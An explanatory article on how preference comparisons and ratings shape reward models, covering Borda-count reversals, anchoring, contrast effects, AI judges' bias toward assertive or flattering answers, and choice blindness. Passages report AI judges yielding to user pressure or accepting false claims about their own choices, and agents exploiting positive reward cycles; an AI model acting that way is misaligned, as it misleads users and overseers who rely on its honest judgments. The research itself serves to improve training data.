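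Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, the judge's instructions and random lapses. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the data are unlimited and the reward model can assign any score to any answer, then Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means their average win rate.

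Their theory also shows how this makes rewards context-relative. If judge $z$ assigns utility $u(a,z)$ to answer $a$, then

$$\mathrm{Borda}(a)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big],$$

where $F_z$ converts a utility into its percentile among all the alternatives, as that judge sees them. An answer's place in the final ranking therefore depends on its average percentile, not its average utility. Adding C changes the percentiles without changing how much anyone likes A or B.

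In practice, judges compare only a few answers to each prompt. The theorem therefore applies at best approximately, to kinds of answers that the network treats as similar across prompts. If developers stopped sampling answers like C, A could rank first again.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, produced such a reversal in a trained language model. They simulated a population in which two people in five rank red first, green second and blue third, and three in five rank blue first, red second and green third. For every five people, red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, even though a majority put blue first. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons, fitted a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, and used it to train another copy of Gemma to name a favourite colour. The trained copy almost always answered blue when the data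 included only red and blue, but almost always answered red when the data also included green.

A method that trains the policy to win head-to-head comparisons, instead of maximizing a fitted reward, chose blue in both cases. The experiment confirms that ordinary training can turn a small difference in Borda count into a near-certain answer. The researchers designed the experiment's preferences to produce the reversal, so it does not show how often real preferences have this structure.

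### Is the majority's choice better?

The reversal is not necessarily a mistake. In the example with A, B and C, 45 percent of judges rank A last, while nobody ranks B last. Which answer satisfies people more overall depends on how strong their preferences are, and choices alone do not record that. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, even unlimited comparisons do not always reveal which answer has the higher average utility.

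Following the majority can also produce bad results. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on the users' choices will favour leaving the information out, even if the students who need it gain far more than the others lose. In that case, both the Borda count and the majority vote pick the option with lower average utility, since the two methods always agree when there are only two alternatives.

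If hidden context acts like ordinary noise, affecting every answer's utility independently and with the same distribution, then under mild conditions Bradley-Terry still ranks answers by average utility. The serious problems come from systematic disagreement, such as when one group of judges consistently dislikes a kind of answer that another group likes.

Borda counts also give judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55 percent who like A best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 72.5 to 45 percent, and A, still at 55 percent, would come first instead of B.

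Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one kind of hidden context on a real dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher in 4 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for a model trained on both kinds of judgments without labels to tell them apart.

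To fix this, the researchers predict a range of possible utilities for each answer instead of a single score. Scoring answers by the low end of that range cut the 25 percent to 13 percent in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. This scoring lets a developer be cautious about answers that judges disagree on.

Irrelevant alternatives reverse rankings more often when a single score per answer fits the judges' choices poorly. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, average win rates and head-to-head majorities would always give the same order. Xing found a small misfit in Chatbot Arena votes, which suggests that reversals there would mostly affect models with similar scores. Disagreement about particular answers, especially on contested subjects, could be much larger.

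## Are ratings on a scale really absolute?

Scores from 1 to 5 can depend on other answers, as rewards from comparisons do, even when the rater sees each answer alone. The rater still has to decide what deserves a 4, and often does so by recalling other answers, so a 4 may not mean the same thing for every prompt.

### From an impression to a number

The psychologist Allen Parducci described this step in 1965 with *range-frequency theory*. As *Theories of Contextual Judgement* sets it out, a rating $J$ is a weighted average of two quantities:

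$$J_i=wR_i+(1-w)F_i,\qquad F_i=\frac{r_i-1}{N-1}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the range-normalized strength of the impression that item $i$ makes, $r_i$ is the item's rank counted from the bottom, and $N$ is the number of items in the context. $F$ is the share of the other items ranked below item $i$, so every rating depends partly on how many pairwise comparisons the item wins. Experiments suggest that $w$ is about 0.5.

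Take an answer that makes an impression of 5, and convert $J$ to a scale from 1 to 5:

| Other answers in the context | $R$ | $F$ | $J$ | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| 0, 8, 9, 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 6 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 4.2 |

The same answer moves by almost two points, although the impression it makes is constant.

Context may even change the impression. Two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* confirmed that people shift the border of "blue" when blue stimuli become more or less common. When people judged only how similar the colours looked, without category names, their answers still depended on how common each colour was.

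The order of the rater's tasks also matters. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that consumers who rated a service before writing their review gave higher scores to good service and lower scores to bad service than those who wrote first. An annotation form that asks for a justification before the score could therefore make scores less extreme.

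### Arbitrary anchors

Sometimes a scale has no obvious unit until something supplies one, so the values people give can be arbitrary even when their ranking of the items is not. In the best-known demonstration, *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to pay it. Those whose digits were in the lowest fifth offered $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the highest fifth offered $56. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

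In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant sound for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. They later named the lowest payments they would accept for sounds of various lengths, which averaged 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. The ratios between each person's prices for short and long sounds were about the same in both groups, so the higher anchor acted much like a change of unit, multiplying all prices by about 1.5.

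In a version with longer sounds and social security numbers as anchors, people with high numbers again demanded more money than people with low numbers ($5.76 against $3.55), but they did not rank the sound as more annoying in a list with ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus. The first sound people priced also affected later prices. People who began with a 600-second sound asked $5.16 for it, while those who had already priced two shorter sounds asked $7.15.

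If annotators behave like this, two of them could rank all answers identically and still disagree about every score. That is harmless if each annotator rates all the answers to a prompt, but if different annotators handle different prompts, a reward model can learn to score the answers to some prompts too highly because a generous annotator rated them.

The size of the effect is disputed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported a failure to replicate, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in the Data Colada blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that those results were entirely consistent with the original ones. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), a meta-analysis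 of 53 studies, describes the early evidence as strong and the later evidence as weaker and less consistent. The threefold gap in keyboard prices is therefore a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. The response format may matter too. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, anchoring disappeared in the two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two alternatives.

### Assimilation and contrast

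The item just before can pull a rating in either direction. In *assimilation*, a high rating makes the next rating higher. In *contrast*, a good item makes the next one look worse. A simple formula covers both:

$$y_t=q_t+k\,(q_{t-1}-m),$$

where $y_t$ is the rating of item $t$, $q_t$ is its quality and $m$ is the average quality of all items. A positive $k$ gives assimilation and a negative $k$ gives contrast. With $m=6$ and $k=\pm0.25$, the ratings are:

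| | Unbiased | Contrast | Assimilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer worth 4, straight after one worth 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Each answer in a long run of answers worth 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Each answer in a long run of answers worth 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

Contrast exaggerates the gap between unlike neighbours but shrinks the gap between runs, here from 4 points to 3. Assimilation does the opposite. If the order is random, either bias only adds noise, which a reward model can average out given enough data. Either bias is more harmful when the order is related to quality. For example, if annotators rate all the answers to one prompt in a row, contrast removes part of the difference between prompts with good answers and prompts with bad ones, which is the information that ratings were supposed to add. Contrast would also make a policy's progress look smaller if annotators rate its answers in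 successive rounds.

### Evidence from sequences of ratings

Film ratings seem to show assimilation on a large scale. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (Yang, Zhang and Zhou, 2012) analysed about a million ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. After rating a film whose average rating was below 2 stars, users gave the next film 2.72 stars on average. After a film whose average was above 4.5, they gave the next one 4.16.

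Most of this gap exists because people tend to rate bad films near other bad films, not because of bias. Perhaps a website lists them together. When Yang and colleagues subtracted each film's own average, the gap shrank from 1.44 stars to 0.09, with the next rating 0.054 stars too low after a bad film and 0.033 too high after a good one.

Successive ratings still correlated positively for more than 70 percent of users after adjustment for film and user averages. When the researchers shuffled each user's ratings, fewer than half of users had a positive correlation. But shuffling removes any pattern in the order of the films, along with any psychological effect. Someone who loves westerns and rates ten of them in a row will give ten ratings above those films' averages, even if no rating influences the next. Such clusters could also hide a real contrast effect. Observed sequences can't show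 whether one rating influences the next, because nobody assigned the order at random.

In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) showed 50 online workers ten circles one at a time and asked in which tenth of the whole set each circle's size fell. One group saw five small circles and then five large ones, while the other saw the same five large circles twice. Both groups ended with the same five circles, but the first group gave them an average score of 8.99 and the second gave them 6.78.

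This is weaker evidence against absolute ratings than it looks, because the workers were told to rate relative to the set. By my calculation, scores that followed the instructions perfectly would have averaged 8 and 5.5.

The second group clearly made a mistake, because it rated the same five circles 7.94 on average the first time and 6.78 the second time.

Ratings can also contradict what the rater knows. In one test, fifty workers saw five circles in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, where 1 is the smallest and 5 the largest. Afterwards, 25 of them correctly recalled that the last circle was bigger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given the last circle a lower score.

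Wang and Pananjady explain this with a model in which item $t$ gets the score

$$y_t=\frac{r_t}{t+1},$$

plus noise, where $r_t$ is its rank among the items so far. The first circle scores 1/2 whatever its size, because there is nothing to compare it with. The last one ranks second from the bottom out of five and scores 2/6, which is lower. They prove that this rule minimizes the expected squared error for a rater who knows nothing about the items in advance and cannot revise a score. Careful raters would therefore make such mistakes too.

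The model also yields a correction. Multiplying each score by $t+1$ recovers the item's rank when it was rated, and an algorithm can then insert the items into a list one by one. The five circles score 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1/3, which gives the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, so the last circle is correctly inserted between the first and the second. This method often did better than sorting by raw scores, both in simulations and on the workers' data. It requires a record of the order in which each rater saw the items, and because it returns only a ranking, it cannot restore an absolute level.

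### Giving every rater the same anchor

Another remedy is to choose the anchor deliberately. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, had 77 workers rate the readability and coherence of chatbot replies with any number they liked. About half also saw a standard reply valued at 100. Seeing it raised the average rating from 58.92 to 72.94 when both questions were on one screen, and from 61.25 to 69.02 when they were on separate screens.

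Agreement between raters also mostly rose. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, it rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for coherence on separate screens, but fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for readability. The experiment cannot show whether the standard reply's number or its text was responsible, because workers saw either both or neither.

Higher agreement doesn't prove that the ratings became more accurate. When Ariely and colleagues had people in small groups bid against each other for the chance to be paid for hearing the sound, the bids within each group converged, but towards a level that depended on the group's arbitrary anchor. A shared anchor is still useful as a common reference point if the developer keeps it the same for every prompt. If the standard reply changes with each prompt, a score of 100 means something different each time.

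### Feedback that depends on the learner

When people train an agent, the most natural reference point is its earlier behavior. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports six randomized trials with 900 participants, who watched videos of agents playing the Atari games Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout. Participants rated a weak, moderate or strong player and then a moderate one, on a scale from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). Despite these labels, the moderate player in all three games got higher ratings after a weak player and lower ratings after a strong one than when people saw it first ($p<0.01$ in each case).

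When the game score was visible in Pong, the drop in ratings after a strong player was no longer significant ($p=0.07$). The effect was also not significant when the player being rated was itself nearly fully trained.

The headline finding that contrast cut agents' performance by up to 98 percent comes from simulated trainers. Ramesh and colleagues multiplied the game's true rewards by a factor that shrank as the agent's best score rose. When the factor fell steeply, the score in Breakout dropped from 24.2 to 0.4. When it fell gently and only once, halfway through training, agents did slightly or much better than with undistorted rewards in all four games tested. The researchers chose the size of the distortion instead of estimating it from their participants, so the simulations show that a drifting scale can ruin training, but they don't show that human contrast would do so.

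MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found a similar dependence but regard it as useful. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. They gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every group saw it take the same acceptable route, a safe detour. The average feedback for the first step of that route was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good.

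This resembles an advantage, which can turn from positive to negative for the same action as the policy improves. Praise for the best action should also fade as the action becomes routine, because its advantage approaches zero. But the match is imperfect. The acceptable dog was only repeating its earlier behavior, which implies an advantage near zero, yet it received the harshest feedback of all.

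Contrast and deliberate teaching could both produce this pattern. The Atari participants were only rating what they saw, which makes contrast the likelier cause there, while the dog's trainers may have wanted to encourage improvement. The distinction matters less for the training algorithm than how it uses the number. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback $f$ directly as an advantage:

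$$\Delta\theta=\alpha f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $a$ is the action taken in situation $s$. Positive feedback makes the action more probable, and negative feedback makes it less so.

An algorithm that treats the same feedback as a reward tries to collect as much of it as possible. If a trainer gives +2 when the dog returns to the path and −1 when it strays, the dog gains 1 point each time it strays and returns, so it has no reason to reach its destination. Researchers call this a *positive reward cycle*.

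Learning to predict the feedback also fails. TAMER, an earlier algorithm, estimates the feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a robot, giving many quick rewards for staying still near a ball and then rewarding the robot for moving forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after one small reward for this, it moved forward. The small reward had lowered the estimate for staying, much as a single 1 lowers an average of 10. With COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. COACH taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, though the trainer was one of its inventors.

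When feedback depends on the policy, the ratings used to train a reward model go out of date. Annotators might praise an answer when the policy is weak and criticise the same answer later, and a reward model trained on both ratings would learn an average that fits neither period. It is uncertain how strongly this affects language models, since annotators may see answers from many models and have no clear idea of how any one policy usually behaves.

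### Judging decisions or outcomes

Even a choice between two options can conceal a reference point. Reward learning for agents usually assumes that people prefer the sequence of actions with the larger sum of rewards, its *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the sequence with less *regret*, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. When each action has a certain outcome,

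$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that an agent can still obtain from situation $s$.

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal four moves away. One route goes two moves away from the goal and picks up a coin. Its partial return is −1, and its regret is $46-(-1+44)=3$. The other route goes two moves towards the goal. Its partial return is −2, and its regret is $46-(-2+48)=0$. The logistic formula predicts that 73 percent of people prefer the coin route if it uses partial return, and that 95 percent prefer the route towards the goal if it uses regret.

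Knox and colleagues found that regret described people's preferences better than partial return did. They also proved that, with unlimited data, learning from preferences identifies the best policies if the preferences are based on regret, but sometimes fails to if they are based on partial return. Unlike COACH's advantage, regret has a fixed reference point, because the best possible behaviour does not change as the agent learns.

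The models agree when a rater compares two complete answers to the same prompt, because the best possible answer is the same for both and its value cancels out of the comparison. That value does not cancel when a rater scores a single answer, so the models can disagree about ratings. For example, if a user asks for something impossible, a polite explanation may be worth little to the user but still be the best available answer. A rater who judges the outcome might give it a 2, while one who judges the decision might give it a 5.

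*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer assumes partial return. The fitted "reward" is then the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each situation and negative for the rest. Without errors, this is harmless because an agent that maximizes it still takes the best actions. But comparisons between sequences of equal length don't determine whether the fit has added a constant to every step. In the vehicle example, stepping away from the goal and back incurs 2 points of regret. If the fit happens to add more than 1 point to every step, driving back and forth forever earns more reward than arriving, which recreates the positive reward cycle.

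Developers could also try to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a similar delivery game, after teaching all participants its rewards. In an experiment with 179 people, displaying each route's partial return or regret moved preferences towards the displayed quantity, even without an instruction to use it. Displaying these quantities is impractical outside the laboratory, where nobody knows the true rewards.

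Training people to judge by partial return or by regret also worked, with 10 people per group. But rewards fitted to the choices of people trained on partial return performed comparatively poorly. With larger training sets, choices from people trained on regret gave better results even when the fitting assumed partial return.

The simplest method was to change the question, with 9 people per group. Compared with asking which path people preferred, asking which had "better immediate outcomes" shifted choices slightly towards partial return ($p<0.05$), while asking which reflected "better decision-making" produced no significant shift towards regret. This may be because people already judge decisions when the question doesn't specify what to judge. If so, a developer who wants ratings of outcomes has to ask for them explicitly.

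## Which gives better training labels, comparing answers or rating them one at a time?

A developer can show a judge two answers to a prompt side by side or one at a time, and this choice alone can reverse which answer looks better. Psychologists call the two settings joint and separate evaluation. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among students who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered more.

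Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, whereas everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. Someone who sees one dictionary therefore judges it mainly by its cover, and the number of entries starts to count only when there is another number beside it. To test this, Hsee had 112 students set salaries for two programmers, one with more experience of a fictitious programming language and the other with better grades on the university's five-point scale. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

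| Programmer | Both seen together | Each seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs written, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs written, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Background knowledge can make an attribute easier to judge without a comparison. In an example from Hsee and colleagues, two applicants score 610 and 590 on an admissions test. Evaluators who see one applicant each and know nothing about the test should rate the two about the same. If they know that the average is 600, the first applicant looks good and the second looks bad. If they know only that the average is 500, both look good. A rating guide that describes typical, excellent and terrible answers could help annotators in the same way.

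Comparing options sometimes corrects a clear mistake. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one of two dinnerware sets valued 24 intact pieces more highly than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones, although the larger set included the same 24. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. In other cases it is unclear which judgment to trust. Hsee and colleagues describe a dispute in which 75 percent of people who compared two settlements preferred receiving $600 while a neighbour received $800 to receiving $500 each. When considering the settlements one at a time, however, 71 percent rated the equal split as more acceptable.

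### The same answers, rated and compared

Comparing two answers directly can give more accurate labels than rating each one and seeing which rating is higher. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this in seven tasks with 100 online workers each. Some workers estimated numbers and others picked the larger of two items. When the researchers converted the estimates into comparisons, 18 percent were wrong for the areas of circles and 46 percent for the distances between cities. Direct comparisons were wrong only 6 and 17 percent of the time. People apparently don't compare things by first scoring each one. If they did, their ratings would contain at least as much information as their comparisons.

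The advantage of comparisons was smaller in the two tasks without correct answers, which are more like judging a chatbot. Workers' direct choices between advertising taglines contradicted each other 29 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for their ratings converted into choices. For the relevance of search results, the figures were 22 and 27 percent. A choice also carries at most one bit of information, while a score can carry several. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as judgments accumulate, so comparisons are better when their noise is low enough. They advise measuring the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing a format.

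Ratings and pairwise comparisons of language model answers often give different labels. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise choices for answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The two formats disagreed on just under 60 percent of pairs, both for people (500 pairs) and for GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs). Most of these disagreements were a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats gave opposite winners in 14 percent of all pairs for people and 9 percent for GPT-3.5.

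When people picked a winner both by comparing answers and by rating them one at a time, the two winners differed about a third of the time. The format is probably not the only cause, because people also disagreed within one format. A fourth annotator's choices matched the majority of three others only 63 percent of the time, even counting half a match when only one side called a tie.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices between answers and another on its ratings, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, selection with the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate from 34 percent to 45 percent, and selection with the one trained on ratings raised it to 39 percent. When people rated the answers one at a time, the reward model trained on ratings came out slightly ahead. A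 test can therefore favour a reward model trained on labels in the same format as the test.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, matched the data more closely. Annotators saw two answers to each prompt, rated both, and then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the ratings gave a score of 93.0 and the choices 91.5. The choices nearly caught up, at 92.7, when the researchers multiplied each pair's loss by $m$, the stated strength of preference from 1 to 3:

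$$\mathcal{L}=-m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Training on the ratings first and then on these weighted choices gave 93.7, so each format supplied information that the other lacked. For example, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness rating. The ratings supplied a scale. Scores from the rating-based model typically stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, while those from the best choice-based model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. But annotators saw both answers when they rated them, so the experiment compares response formats and cannot show what happens when judges see each answer alone.

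### Style and the missing ties

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, did have answers rated separately, but by AI judges instead of people. Four open models from the Llama and Qwen families either compared two answers, with a tie allowed, or scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. For comparisons, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and combined the judge's verdicts.

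One experiment used pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chatbots, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style, with instructions not to change its factual claims, even wrong ones. The table shows how often the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

| Added style | Comparing two answers | Scoring each alone |
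|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

MT-Bench has no objectively correct verdicts, so some of these flips could reflect a real preference for politer answers, or a reaction to any rewording at all. A further experiment avoided this problem by using 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges were told to assess only whether the answers followed the rules, so the correct verdict was a tie when two answers followed them equally well. In these cases, judges who compared the answers declared a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time, while judges who scored each answer separately gave equal scores 85 to 93 percent of the time.

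A good judge must recognize better answers as well as resist style, since a judge who gave every answer a 5 would never be swayed by a confident tone. Tripathi and colleagues therefore paired an answer that followed all the rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Comparing the answers and scoring them separately both usually identified the better one. When the researchers made the rule-breaking answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules, while separate scores remained as accurate as before.

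A developer could exploit this weakness to climb a leaderboard. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose steeply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on separate scores. These results come from open models judging answers against rules that are easy to check. Humans and stronger AI judges may behave differently, and separate scores may do worse when answers differ subtly in quality.

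### When ties hide real differences

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) describes a case where separate scores failed to capture subtle differences between answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values, and 67 percent of pairs tied. According to reference scores supplied with the data, picking the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved.

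Suppose four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same score. Choosing among them at random yields an answer worth 0.74 on average, when the best is worth 0.90. Recalibrating the scores later cannot fix this, because any formula applied to the scores alone keeps equal scores equal.

Landesberg then had the same judge compare answers directly on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21 to 61 percent. In the 3,662 pairs that had tied on scores although the reference scores differed, the direct comparison picked the better answer 78.5 percent of the time. The judge had therefore been able to tell many of these answers apart, but its scores didn't show it. (The 61 percent is somewhat flattering, since 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.)

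The evidence is mixed on whether comparisons or scores work better for choosing among four answers. When the judge compared all six possible pairs, comparisons achieved less of the possible improvement than scores did, 12 percent against 26 with GPT-4.1-mini and 69 percent against 80 with GPT-5. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts. On 3,741 prompts where only some pairs were compared, comparisons did better, with 51 percent against 21.

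### Sensitivity and bias

Tripathi's and Landesberg's results are compatible, because a judge can be sensitive to small differences and still respond to the wrong ones. A judge's impressions of two answers might be 5.1 and 5.4, for example. Both round to a rating of 5, but a judge forced to choose would pick the second. That choice captures a real difference if the extra 0.3 comes from a corrected date. But if it comes from a confident tone, the comparison produces a false label where the ratings would have given a harmless tie.

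Rounding cannot explain everything, though. If judges formed the same impressions in both formats, an assertive answer that broke the rules but won a comparison should also have scored at least as high as its rival. In Tripathi's experiment, separate scores mostly favoured the answer that followed the rules, so comparing the answers must have changed what the judges weighed. Hsee's hypothesis suggests a reason. A missing paragraph is easy to spot in a single answer, but assertiveness is a matter of degree and may stand out only next to a less assertive answer. By the same reasoning, comparison should help when an answer's substance is hard to judge alone, for example when judges must decide whether a medical answer leaves out important exceptions. Neither prediction has been tested directly on AI judges yet.

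Comparisons also remove some biases. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the scores judges and reward models gave to single answers shifted strongly with the language of the answer, while their accuracy on pairs remained high and stable across languages. If a judge overrates everything written in Italian, two Italian answers gain equally, so the bias cancels when they are compared. Anchors and other quirks in how a judge uses the rating scale also cancel if they affect both answers equally. A bias towards assertive answers cancels only if both answers are equally assertive.

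When a judge rates two answers almost equally, a forced choice between them can be close to arbitrary. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the most common one, and for 28 percent of the tasks more than a fifth did. When the judges scored the answers separately, the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The order of the answers varied at random between trials, so some of the inconsistency came from a preference for one position. One judge favoured the answer shown first on 72 percent of the tasks.

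As with human judges, the split between repeated verdicts helps show how close two answers are, but only if a developer keeps all the verdicts. A developer who records just one may train on the less common verdict. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 repetitions on average for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict 95 percent of the time. Repetition doesn't correct a consistent bias, however, because a judge that always prefers the assertive answer will choose it every time, even when it is worse. This bias is more dangerous when developers use win rates directly as training rewards.

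Wang and colleagues instead required three to five annotators to pick a side even on close pairs, averaged the three most similar verdicts, and discarded the 22 percent of pairs whose average rounded to zero. This raised agreement among the remaining labels, but it also removed examples that could have taught the reward model to give similar answers similar scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar score gaps whether annotators agreed or disagreed about a pair, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

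Comparisons are usually the better labels for choosing between similar answers to one prompt, provided that the judge compares each pair in both orders and more than once, and that the developer has checked for stylistic bias. Separate ratings are safer for requirements that a judge can verify in a single answer. They can also capture differences between prompts. In Landesberg's data, 74 percent of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts, and the scores correlated more strongly with the reference across the whole dataset (0.47) than within prompts (0.27).

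### Choice blindness

All of this assumes that a judge's choice reflects an existing preference. Psychologists have challenged this assumption with experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched their choice and then defend the option they rejected. In the best-known version, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13 percent of the switches at the time.

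*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the method to AI training data. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, they saw their selected answer again and explained why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection. Participants failed to report 91 percent of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One person had chosen a long explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When this person was shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

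The figure probably overstates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a switch as detected only if the written explanation explicitly mentioned it, but 40 percent of participants showed some sign of awareness during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of their explanations fitted their original choice better than the answer on the screen. The experiment does show that a written justification is weak evidence that an annotator holds a stable preference, which matters for developers who use justifications to check label quality. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

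AI judges have a related weakness. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine models almost always objected. The others accepted the false claim in 4 to 33 percent of cases, more often when their original preference was weak. Some of the objections depended on the model seeing its earlier reasoning. When the first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Open pressure was far more effective than the false claim. When the user correctly stated the model's choice but argued for the other answer, the typical model gave in 91 percent of the time.

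### Why accuracy hid the corrupted labels

Wu tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in part of a dataset with 160,800 training pairs and training two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The swaps simulate unreliable labels. Annotation platforms record the original choice, so the 91 percent is not an estimate of how many real labels are wrong.

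Researchers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and with 30 percent swapped its accuracy was still above 61 percent. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was much more sensitive to swapped labels. It halved at about 16 percent swapped for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one.

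The Bradley-Terry model explains the difference. If a share $p$ of judges prefer an answer and a random share $s$ of labels are swapped, the data show a preference rate of

$$p'=\tfrac12+(1-2s)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

As long as $s$ is below one half, $p'$ stays on the same side of 50 percent as $p$, so with enough data the reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, but the gap between their scores shrinks. With $p=0.88$ and $s=0.3$, the observed rate is 65 percent, and the fitted gap falls from 2.0 to 0.63. Pairwise accuracy is unaffected by this change because it counts only which answer has the higher score.

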